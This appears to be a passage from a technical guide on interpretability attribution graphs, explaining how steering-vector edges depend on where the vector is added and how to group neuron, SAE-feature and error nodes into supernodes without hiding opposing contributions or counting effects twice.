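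A steering vector is easier to treat as a source, because the experimenter chooses its strength and adds it from outside. With strength $\beta$ and direction $v$, its edge into a target is $\beta\, r_t^{\top} J v$. Its edges depend on where it is added. In the example, adding $(0, 2)$ after the checkpoint directly lowers the logit by 1. Adding it before the checkpoint raises the SAE feature by 0.2, which raises the logit by 0.2, and changes the error node by $(-0.2, 2)$, which lowers the logit by 1.2. The total is the same, but a graph without edges into the error node would show only the increase. A strong steering vector can also change the attention weights and the active set, so its edges should come with a test of the real intervention.

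### Groups of different nodes

Analysts merge related nodes into supernodes to make a large graph readable. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) clusters features automatically to reduce the work of labelling supernodes. When a supernode contains different kinds of node, the analyst should add up their edges, not their activations, because the activations are not on a common scale. For example, a neuron with an activation of 0.5 and a write vector of length 4 and an SAE feature with an activation of 2 and a write vector of length 1 both write a vector of length 2.

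Summing the edges of grouped nodes can hide opposing contributions. If a neuron contributes 5 to a logit and an SAE feature with a similar label contributes −4, their supernode has a net edge of 1 and looks unimportant. The analyst can show the positive and negative totals separately, or split the group by sign, as ADAG tends to do with neurons. A neuron's two poles should also be in separate groups if they have different meanings.

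Grouping nodes can also lead to double counting. In the three-node example, grouping the neuron with the SAE feature makes their edge of 1.9 internal. The group then sends 1.9 to the logit through the SAE feature and −0.4 through the error node. These paths already include the neuron's total effect of 1.5, so adding it would count the neuron twice. The error node should stay outside the group, because a shared label would suggest that the analyst had interpreted the unexplained part of the stream.
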